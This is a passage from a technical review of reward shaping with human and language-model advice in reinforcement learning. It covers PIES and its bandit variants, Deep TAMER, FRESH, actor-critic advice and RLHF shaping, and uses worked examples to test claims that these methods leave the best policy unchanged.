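Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent keeps two tables. One holds Q, learned from environment reward only, and the other holds Φ, learned from the advice as in DPBA. The tables meet only when the agent picks an action. In each episode the agent proceeds as follows:

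1. It chooses the action with the highest Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a), apart from occasional random moves.
2. It updates Q by the Sarsa rule, with R as the reward.
3. It updates Φ by the same rule, with −R_h as the reward.
4. When the episode ends, it lowers ξ by 1/C, until ξ reaches zero.

Φ estimates the negative of the advice's value, so subtracting it favours the actions that lead to the most advice reward. In a 2020 master's thesis, Behboudian removes both minus signs by learning Φ from R_h itself and adding ξΦ, which gives the same choices.

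The weight ξ starts at 1, and the constant C sets how many episodes the advice lasts. With C = 5, ξ is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the first five episodes and zero from the sixth. After that, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner whose table reflects experience gathered under the adviser's influence. The guarantee follows from Sarsa's convergence conditions, without a telescoping sum, but it holds only if the agent keeps exploring after ξ reaches zero.

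Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on the four-cell grid with both kinds of advice, then on larger tasks with helpful advice only. The journal version adds mountain car, with episodes of at most 10,000 steps.

| Task | Advice | Values of C tried | Best C | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell grid | Harmful | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 | 50 | Found the best route |
| Four-cell grid | Helpful | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 50 | 50 | Slightly faster than Sarsa |
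| 20-by-20 grid | Helpful | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 | 50 | Faster than Sarsa |
| Cart-pole | Helpful | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 | 30 | Faster than Sarsa |
| Mountain car | Helpful | 200, 300, 400, 500 | 500 | 20 | Faster than Sarsa |

The gain on the small grid was modest because an agent without advice also solves it within a few episodes. PIES beat corrected DPBA whenever the advice was helpful, and the two behaved similarly when it was harmful.

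These results support the claim that PIES can speed up learning from good advice. The evidence that it recovers from bad advice is more limited, since it comes from four cells, but that claim rests mainly on theory. Behboudian and colleagues did not plot PIES against the original DPBA on the larger tasks, so it is unclear how much learning speed, if any, a designer gives up for the guarantee.

### Long-term advice or immediate approval

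PIES closely resembles Knox and Stone's action biasing, which also adds a fading bonus only when the agent chooses an action. In action biasing the bonus is Ĥ(s,a), the approval predicted for that one action, whereas in PIES it is the total advice the agent can expect from that action onwards. If the discount factor for the advice were zero, Φ would equal −R_h, and PIES would be action biasing with R_h in place of Ĥ.

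Behboudian and colleagues regard the long-term total as the more general choice, because reinforcement learning normally maximises future reward and not just the next reward. The long-term total helps when advice is sparse. If a trainer in the three-state corridor approves only of the move from state 2 into the goal, action biasing guides the agent only in state 2. PIES spreads the approval backwards, so a forward move gets a bonus of 0.95 in state 1 and 0.90 in state 0 when ξ is 1.

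But a long-term total can also lead the agent into a loop. If the trainer approves of every forward move, a PIES agent with accurate estimates prefers stepping back from state 2 whenever ξ is above about 0.57. With C = 50, ξ stays above that value for the first 22 episodes. Since ξ falls only when an episode ends, the agent could loop forever unless the program cuts episodes short, as it did in all of these experiments. With the same approval and a weight of 1, action biasing sends the agent forward at once because the backward move earns no bonus.

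This matters for human trainers, whose feedback often contains such loops, as Knox and Stone's maze experiment showed. The advice in the PIES experiments came from formulas. On the 20-by-20 grid, that advice also allowed a loop, but PIES still learned faster than Sarsa, so a loop does not necessarily cause problems in a given task. Behboudian and colleagues discuss Knox and Stone's results at length but didn't compare the two methods experimentally.

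The PIES paper also cites an older, related method, heuristically accelerated Q-learning, which Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa published in 2004. It adds a heuristic to the action values when the agent chooses an action, and the heuristic changes along with the agent's estimates of Q. Its inventors proved that it preserves the best policy under certain assumptions. PIES instead learns its bonus from outside advice, separately from Q, and its guarantee depends on the bonus's weight fading.

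### How fast to fade the advice

The best value of C on the four-cell grid was 5 for harmful advice and 50 for helpful advice. Each was at the edge of the range that Behboudian and colleagues tried, so an even shorter or longer fade might have done better. They advise setting C according to how good the advice is, but a designer who knew that the advice was bad would not use it. The reported curves therefore show PIES with C chosen to suit the quality of the advice, which designers are usually unsure about.

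The journal version partly answers this objection with results for the other values of C. When the advice was helpful, the choice of C hardly mattered. When the advice was harmful and C was 50, the agent still found the best route soon after ξ reached zero. A poor choice of C therefore slows learning but doesn't change the final policy.

That time can be considerable in a larger task. On the four-cell grid, 50 episodes of at most 100 steps take no more than 5,000 steps. On the 20-by-20 grid, where an episode can last 10,000 steps, misleading advice with C = 100 could in the worst case waste a million steps. Behboudian and colleagues leave better schedules to future work and suggest that the agent might learn ξ from the quality of the advice, perhaps separately for different areas of the task. Knox and Stone's weights for live training already varied by area, but they depended on where the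 trainer had given feedback, not on how good the feedback was.

### Choosing between advice and experience

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the fixed schedule with a choice the agent makes based on its results. It treats the problem as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice among options, or "arms", with unknown average payoffs. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one of two arms, which are to follow Q (its own estimates from environment reward) or Φ (learned from the advice). The arm's payoff is the environment reward the agent collects in that episode.

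Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that each arm's average reward stays the same. Here the Q arm improves as the agent learns, so an algorithm that chooses arms by their past rewards may settle on mediocre advice that yields reward immediately.

Satsangi and Behboudian's simplest test shows how this happens. The advice arm's average reward stays at 0.5. The other arm's reward starts near 0 and rises by 0.01 each time the agent picks it, up to a fixed ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.95, the agent has to pick the rising arm about 100 times before that arm's average reward so far passes 0.5. If the agent applies the ε-greedy rule to these running averages, with ε at 0.1, it tries the worse-looking arm in one episode out of 20. It would then need around 2,000 episodes to discover that the rising arm is better, but the experiment lasted 1,000.

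They propose three rules that allow for improvement:

- Lazy PIES (LPIES) picks either arm with equal probability. If the average payoff from following the advice falls below the average from following Q, it drops the advice for good.
- Racing PIES (RPIES) also picks at random, but it compares forecasts of future payoffs. It drops the advice only when the most optimistic forecast for the advice is below the most pessimistic one for Q.
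- Upper-confidence PIES (UPIES) picks the arm with the more optimistic forecast in each episode. The forecast includes a bonus for arms that the agent has rarely tried.

The optimistic forecasts come from a small neural network that fits a curve to each arm's past payoffs. Satsangi and Behboudian don't allow negative weights in the network, so its curve can never slope downwards. For the pessimistic forecast, RPIES takes the arm's average payoff so far and subtracts a margin for chance. If payoffs only rise, the future average can't be lower than the past one.

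LPIES and RPIES never drop the Q arm, so the agent always has a way to learn the original task. Satsangi and Behboudian base their claim of policy invariance on this. If the advice is optimal, the agent may keep following it in half of the episodes under either rule, which does no harm.

RPIES and UPIES assume that an arm's expected payoff never falls as the agent uses it more, and that it does not depend on how often the agent has used the other arm. Satsangi and Behboudian call both assumptions strong. The second conflicts with the purpose of the method, because following good advice is supposed to give the agent experience that improves Q, so using one arm changes the payoff of the other. RPIES also treats successive forecasts as independent samples, although each network trains on almost the same data as the one before. Its error margins are therefore rough guides, not true probabilities.

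### Results of the bandit rules

In the two-armed test, UPIES settled on the better arm for all four ceilings of the rising arm (0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95). It collected the least reward when the ceiling was 0.25, because it kept trying the rising arm until it had enough evidence that it would never overtake the other. A version whose curves could slope downwards did worse for the higher ceilings, because a few unlucky payoffs in a row could make it stop choosing the rising arm.

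The next test used a 20-by-20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 per step. Good advice gave 0.1 for moving east or south, towards the goal, and hostile advice gave 0.1 for moving west or north. Well-meant but mediocre advice gave 0.1 for moving east, which led the agent to a nearer corner where it received 5 and the episode ended.

| Advice | LPIES | RPIES | UPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
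| Good | Faster than no advice | Faster than no advice | Faster than no advice |
| Hostile | Dropped the advice at once | Briefly distracted, then recovered | Briefly distracted, then recovered |
| Mediocre | No result given | Recovered slowly | Recovered almost as fast as an agent without advice |

With mediocre advice, the simple rule that follows past averages kept taking the reward of 5. This case is the most informative of the three because bad results reveal hostile advice, while advice that leads to a small success looks good until the agent has learned to do better.

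Satsangi and Behboudian also tested deep Q-networks, agents that store their action values in a neural network. The adviser was a second network that had already learned the task, and the agent earned a small advice reward for choosing the same action. In cart-pole, all three rules beat an agent without advice, and UPIES was the fastest because it followed the adviser more often. To save computing time, they tested only UPIES in the video game Pong, which the agent learned from screen pixels. UPIES needed fewer episodes than an agent without advice, although following the adviser did not always win the game.

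The bandit rules remove the need to set C, but Satsangi and Behboudian do not report a comparison with the original PIES, so it is unclear how the rules would perform against a tuned schedule, or even one based on a moderate guess. The advice in their experiments again came from formulas and trained programs.

Judging advice by the total reward from whole episodes could also lead an agent to reject good advice from a human trainer. If the trainer in the corridor approves of every forward move, an agent that maximises this approval loops and never reaches the goal. The advice arm then receives no task reward, and LPIES would drop the advice even though every press was correct. Good advice could also be lost when a trainer advises well in one part of a task and poorly in another, because the agent has to accept or reject all of the advice for an entire episode. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest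 applying UPIES to each state and action at every step instead, which would let the agent follow a trainer in some situations and ignore them in others.

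## Human signals as potentials in deep learning and language models, 2018 to 2026

Most of the agents described so far stored their estimates in a table or in a formula with hand-chosen inputs. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. The network can work from raw video frames, but exactly the same state rarely occurs twice, so a model of human approval has to generalise from very few signals. Stored experience can contain outdated potentials, and many deep learning agents have no obvious step at which to add an action potential back.

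### Learning approval from pixels

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER to the Atari game Bowling. The agent's state was the two latest screen images, or 51,200 numbers. A trainer gives only about 1,000 signals in a 15-minute session, too few to train a large network from scratch. The researchers therefore first trained part of the network, without human input, to compress images from random play into 100 numbers. Feedback then had to adjust only a small network that predicted approval for each action from those 100 numbers. The program also stored and reused every signal, so it could update the network every 10 steps even though a new signal arrived only about every 25.

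Nine people trained agents this way. Every agent at least matched its trainer's own score, and six beat it. The original TAMER, which uses a linear model, learned nothing useful from the same images in the same time.

Like the original, Deep TAMER uses no potential. It also ignores the game's score, so it has no environment reward to protect.

Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, kept the score and added human feedback to it. An operator watched recordings of the agent's play and marked actions and states as good or bad. A set of networks learned to predict these marks, and the program ignored a prediction when the networks disagreed too much. The agent then learned from

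R′ = R + 0.2rₐ + 0.1rₛ

where rₐ is 1 if the agent takes the action the networks predict to be best, and rₛ is 1 if it reaches a state they predict to be good. In Bowling the agent averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than a human expert, and in Skiing it equalled the expert. Deep TAMER had averaged around 180 in Bowling without the score, so the environment reward seems to have added little there.

FRESH does not use a potential either. Xiao and colleagues noticed that agents could get stuck in cycles early in training, so they added a penalty whenever the screen barely changed between steps. The penalty discourages standing still, but not looping through several different screens. They suggest converting the predictions into a potential in future work.

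Their results suggest that a useful potential would depend on actions as well as states. In Bowling, feedback on actions alone worked almost as well as feedback on both, while feedback on states alone was not enough. This fits Knox and Stone's earlier finding that approval is more informative about actions than about states. However, the operators did not show the usual bias towards praise, and gave about five "bad" marks for every "good" one. Their task differed from that of a trainer pressing a button, because they reviewed recordings that began with random play and could skip anything they were unsure about.

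### Potentials that go out of date

Many deep learning agents store their past moves and rewards in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the human model later changes, the stored shaping rewards still reflect the old potential.

Suppose an agent in the three-state corridor moves from state 1, with potential 1, to state 2, with potential 2. With γ = 0.95, its shaping reward is 0.95 × 2 − 1 = 0.90. More feedback then changes the potentials to 2 and 4. The program can keep the stored reward of 0.90 or recompute it with both new potentials, which gives 0.95 × 4 − 2 = 1.80. It must not update only the second potential, because that would give 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.80, and no other move would cancel the extra 1.

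Bahrpeyma explains that both permissible choices have drawbacks. Keeping the stored reward preserves what the agent received, but each training sample then mixes rewards from many versions of the potential. Recomputing every stored reward makes the sample consistent, but the network's learning target then changes whenever the potential does. The survey found no controlled study comparing the two. Agents that learn only from fresh experience avoid the storage problem, although their rewards still change with the potential.

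Neural networks also weaken the link between shaping and initial values. Wiewiora's equivalence relies on table updates that change one entry at a time, but an update to a network changes many estimates at once and depends on the network's initial weights. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well deep agents learned, although in the basic theory such a constant shifts every policy's return equally and makes no difference.

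### Action advice for agents that store a policy

Look-ahead advice uses a potential over states and actions, which the agent must add back when it compares action values. A policy-gradient agent adjusts the probability of each action directly instead of comparing action values. Its best policy may also be random, for example when two places look identical but require different moves, and then always picking the highest-valued action would be wrong.

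Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, looked for another place to make the correction. They first considered REINFORCE, which updates the policy after an episode ends, using the total reward that followed each action. Look-ahead advice subtracts Φ(s,a) from that total, which biases the policy. Removing the whole shaping contribution eliminates the bias but also the advice, leaving ordinary REINFORCE.

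An actor-critic algorithm gives the advice time to work, because its critic estimates future reward and takes a while to become accurate. With look-ahead advice, the critic's error is

δ = R + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The critic learns from δ, and the actor learns from δ + Φ(s,a). Once the critic is accurate, V(s′) is lower than the original value by the average potential of the actions the policy takes in s′. The term γΦ(s′,a′) makes up the difference, so on average the actor gets the same signal as it would without advice. Before the critic is accurate, the advice can still steer the actor. Xiao and colleagues prove that the actor converges to a policy where small changes cannot improve the original return, up to an error that depends on how well the critic can represent the values. The proof assumes a linear critic that learns faster than the actor.

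Look-back advice seems simpler because the agent has nothing to add back, so Xiao and colleagues leave the actor's update unchanged.

They tested both forms on two tasks, using potentials they wrote themselves. One was a 10-by-10 grid with a puddle to jump over and two cells that the agent could not tell apart. The other was mountain car with a continuous range of forces, where the advice was to push in the direction the car was already moving. Using force reduced the reward, so an agent could end up sitting still in the valley.

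| Shaping | Grid: episodes to learn the route | Mountain car: runs that learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 125 | 10% |
| Potential over states | Slightly fewer | 20% |
| Look-ahead advice | About 125 | 40% |
| Look-back advice | About 25 | 100% |

The mountain-car figures come from 10 runs per method. The state potential rose towards the goal, which discouraged the car from backing up to gain speed.

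Xiao and colleagues suggest that look-ahead advice did worse because it relies on a poor estimate of the next action. Another likely reason is that the current action's potential cancels out of the actor's signal, δ + Φ(s,a), leaving only the next action's potential. If the advice is "go forward" everywhere, an agent that chooses between forward and backward at random expects the same bonus after either step, except at the goal. Early in training, look-ahead advice therefore barely favours the action it recommends, whereas look-back advice rewards that action immediately.

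The immediate payment has a cost, which a small calculation with bad advice makes visible. In the corridor, with 5 for reaching the goal, let Φ be 1 for every backward move and 0 for every forward one. The agent always goes forward, and its critic has the correct values of 4.75 for state 1 and 5 for state 2. If the agent once steps back from state 2, the actor's signal is

0 + 1 + 0.95 × 4.75 − 5 = 0.51

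The signal for going forward is 5 − 5 = 0, so the actor makes the mistake more likely. The advice deducts 1/0.95 on the next move, but this algorithm attributes the deduction to that move. The critic's value for state 1 hardly changes, because the agent nearly always arrives there from state 0.

An algorithm that used complete returns would assign the deduction to the backward step and avoid the error. The convergence proof works through only look-ahead advice and treats the look-back case as similar, but the two differ in this example. The perfect score in mountain car may therefore be partly due to look-back advice acting like plain reward. The experiments used only helpful advice, so they could not have exposed the problem.

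### Written instructions as a potential

A person can also describe the task in a sentence before learning starts. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) turned such sentences into potentials for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent can play for a long time without receiving any reward.

They trained a classifier on clips of people playing the game, with descriptions that online workers had written. Some of the training examples paired a description with the wrong behaviour. The classifier receives an instruction, such as one to climb down a ladder, and a record of how often the agent has used each action so far. It outputs the probability that the two are related, p_R, and the probability that they are unrelated, p_U. The potential and the shaping reward are

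Φ = p_R − p_U

F = γΦ(now) − Φ(one step earlier)

If the probability that the agent's actions match the instruction rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the potential rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and with γ = 0.99 the agent earns a shaping reward of about 0.19. If its next actions fit the instruction less well, it loses reward. With this shaping, agents completed their tasks 60% more often on average than agents without language.

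The shaping reward has the potential-based form, but the potential depends on the agent's past actions as well as its place in the game, so two agents on the same ladder can have different potentials. The invariance result therefore applies to a version of the task whose state includes the action counts. These counts also lose much of a sentence's meaning, because they record that the agent jumped but not what it jumped over.

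### When the environment reward defines the task

In Montezuma's Revenge, the environment reward defines success and the human instruction is only advice, so expressing the advice as a potential can stop it from overriding the task. But when developers train a language model on human preferences, those preferences define success.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a method of the first kind. A language model reads a task description and breaks it into subgoals, such as finding a key and opening a door. It then scores the agent's progress towards the current subgoal, g, from 0 to 1. The potential Φ(s,g) is this score times a constant, and the agent receives

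F = γΦ(s′,g) − Φ(s,g)

They argue that wrong scores can slow the agent down but cannot change which policy is best.

The formula supports this argument as long as the subgoal stays the same. But when the agent completes a subgoal, the program adds the new state's potential under the old subgoal to the agent's reward, then on the next move subtracts that state's potential under the new subgoal. The two amounts can differ, and any difference stays in the agent's total reward.

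Suppose an agent in state 1 of the corridor gets a pointless first subgoal, "visit state 0", followed by "reach the goal". Φ is 1 in state 0 under the first subgoal and 0 otherwise. Going straight to the goal is worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. Visiting state 0 first delays the goal by two moves, which lowers the goal's value to 4.29, but the agent earns 0.95 for the visit and loses nothing afterwards. The detour is therefore worth 5.24, so the agent takes it. Using the new subgoal in the first term, as γΦ(s′,g′) − Φ(s,g), would restore the cancellation and leave the detour at 4.29.

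Hounwanou and colleagues checked their proposition on a three-state task with four potentials, one of them up to 20 times as large as the main reward, and the best policy never changed. That task had no subgoals to switch between, so it could not reveal the problem. The published numbers also imply that the final state kept its potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the value of the best policy falls from 0.90 to 0.71, but it would fall to −0.10 if the final potential counted as zero. Keeping the final potential did no harm in these tests, but with a constant potential of −3, staying put would be worth 2 and finishing only 1.47, so the best policy would change. Their method produces no negative scores, but their proposition covers every bounded potential, including this one.

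Pointless subgoals are a realistic concern. Hounwanou and colleagues compared the language model's plans for 20 small grid tasks with subgoals they had written by hand. The plans covered 54.8% of the handwritten subgoals. They averaged eight subgoals each, and 5.3 of these matched nothing on the handwritten lists, although the matching compared words and may have missed some paraphrases. A small training run mainly revealed a mismatch between the wording of the plans and the program that checks whether a subgoal is complete. The researchers left testing whether agents learn faster to a later study.

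Replacing the human rater with a language model avoids some of the difficulties with live trainers, because the model can score every state without reacting late or losing interest. But its scores only estimate what a person would think, and it may repeat the same mistake everywhere, whereas a group of trainers would disagree. Bahrpeyma describes a related 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko that learns a potential from a vision-language model's preferences between stretches of behaviour. The method periodically retrains the potential and recomputes the rewards in the replay buffer. Bahrpeyma could not establish from the published description whether it recomputes both potentials or only one, and so does not endorse the claimed guarantee.

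### When a preference model defines the task

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt and the tokens so far are the state, the next token is the action, and a preference model scores the finished response. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, shaping changes the total reward for every response to a prompt x by the same amount, −Φ(x). Shaping therefore keeps the ranking of those responses the same and only moves reward between tokens, so that training gets earlier feedback on which parts helped.

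Chan and colleagues' *Dense Reward for Free* (2024), which Bahrpeyma includes in the survey, does this openly. It divides the preference model's score among the tokens in proportion to the attention each receives in that model. If a three-token response scores 1 and the shares are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the tokens earn those amounts. This is the same as leaving the whole score at the end and adding a potential of 0.2 after the first token, 0.7 after the second and 0 after the last, so that the final token earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The shares are known only once the response is complete, but the total is still 1 however it is divided. Bahrpeyma accepts the proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

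Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same claim for a method called MeRLa, which adds a second learned score to the preference model's:

R′(x,y) = R(x,y) + αF(x,y)

Here y is the response and α is 0.3. A small network learns F beforehand from 64 auxiliary tasks. Chu wants F to be a sum of potential differences over the tokens:

F(x,y) = Σ [γΦ(x, tokens up to t) − Φ(x, tokens before t)]

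The experiments used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. This algorithm samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with MeRLa |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| MT-Bench, conversation score | 8.58 | 9.14 |
| MATH, correct answers | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 74.8% | 81.2% |

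The win rates, including 61.0% for the model before training, are far higher than models of this size usually get on AlpacaEval, so they are best compared only with one another.

The shaping term does not have the form that policy invariance needs. The network computes F from the whole response, and a penalty in its training only pushes it towards the sum above. Even an exact sum would not be enough. With γ = 1 it reduces to

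F(x,y) = Φ(x,y) − Φ(x)

Chu argues that this does not depend on the policy because it depends only on the first and last states. But the policy chooses the last state, which is the finished response. If responses A and B have preference scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and final potentials of 0 and 1, MeRLa raises B's total to 1.0, above A's.

Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but it would also remove F's effect on training. F would then be the same for every response to a prompt, so GRPO would cancel it when subtracting the group's average. F also couldn't help with the network's main training objective, which is to score preferred responses above rejected ones, because it would be equal for both. The gains in the table therefore come from changing what the preference model rewards, which may well be an improvement but is a correction to the objective, not potential-based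 shaping.

### How the 2026 survey classifies human feedback

Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey first sorts methods by what they do to the environment reward. Some add to it, some replace it, some redistribute it over time, and others leave it unchanged and act on the policy or the choice of action. Only additive methods count as reward shaping. The survey then records the strongest result that still stands for each method. For non-additive methods, that result concerns the method's own objective.

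| Method | What it changes | Strongest result the survey accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) | Adds to the reward | None since the 2020 correction |
| TAMER and Deep TAMER | Replaces the reward | None |
| Policy shaping (Advise) | Policy | None |
| COACH | Policy update | Converges to a locally best policy |
| Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) | Choice of action | Recovers the original best policy as the advice fades |
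| RLHF with an updated preference model | Replaces the reward | None |
| Chan and colleagues' redistribution | Redistributes the reward | Best policy unchanged |
| Müller and Kudenko's learned potential | Adds to the reward | Claimed invariance, not confirmed |

None of the 21 additive methods in the survey's main count takes its changing signal from a live human trainer, partly because of which methods the survey includes. FRESH fits the survey's definition because it adds predicted human feedback to the environment reward and retrains the predictor as new feedback arrives, but it is missing from the table of methods. The survey includes DPBA, which people used live in the Mario demonstration, but lists it under advice.

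The survey also lists no method from 2025 or 2026 that turns a person's corrections, comparisons or speech directly into a potential. Its author calls the list representative, not exhaustive, so such work may exist. The nearest entries are Müller and Kudenko's potential, which uses a model's comparisons, and a 2021 method by Okudo and Yamada, which builds a fixed potential from intermediate states that people name as useful. *Res-HIL*, the 2026 robotics method that learns from human takeovers, uses a plain penalty, much as early systems for spoken advice used plain reward.

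When a live trainer is available, Bahrpeyma recommends using advice that acts on the policy and fades over time, rather than a reward model of the trainer. Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments with action biasing supported a similar conclusion.

### When the environment reward is wrong

Policy invariance protects the environment reward from the human, and it does so even when the human is right.

Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 5 in four moves across a wet floor, or in six moves around it. The designer forgot to penalise the wet floor. With γ = 0.95, the short route is worth 4.29 and the long one 3.87. A person sees the robot step onto the wet floor on its second move and presses the disapproval button.

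If the program adds −1 to the reward for that move, the return from the short route drops to 3.34 and the robot learns to go around. If the program instead gives the wet cell a potential of −1, the robot loses 0.95 on entering the cell and gains 1 on leaving it, and these cancel after discounting. The disapproval may keep the robot off the wet floor for a while, but a robot that learns the task fully will cross it.

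PIES and action biasing give the same result once the person's influence fades. A robot that stops learning early might still avoid the floor, but the designer could not rely on it. Language models have a similar problem. If a preference model scores long answers too highly, a true potential can spread the extra reward over different tokens, but the longest answers still score highest. The developers would have to correct the preference model.

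In principle, a designer could put objections to an outcome, such as the robot getting wet, in the environment reward and hints about how to reach the goal in a potential. However, a button press does not show which of the two the person meant. This question did not arise in the experiments on DPBA and PIES because they judged every agent by the environment reward, and advice that conflicts with the reward is always bad by that measure.
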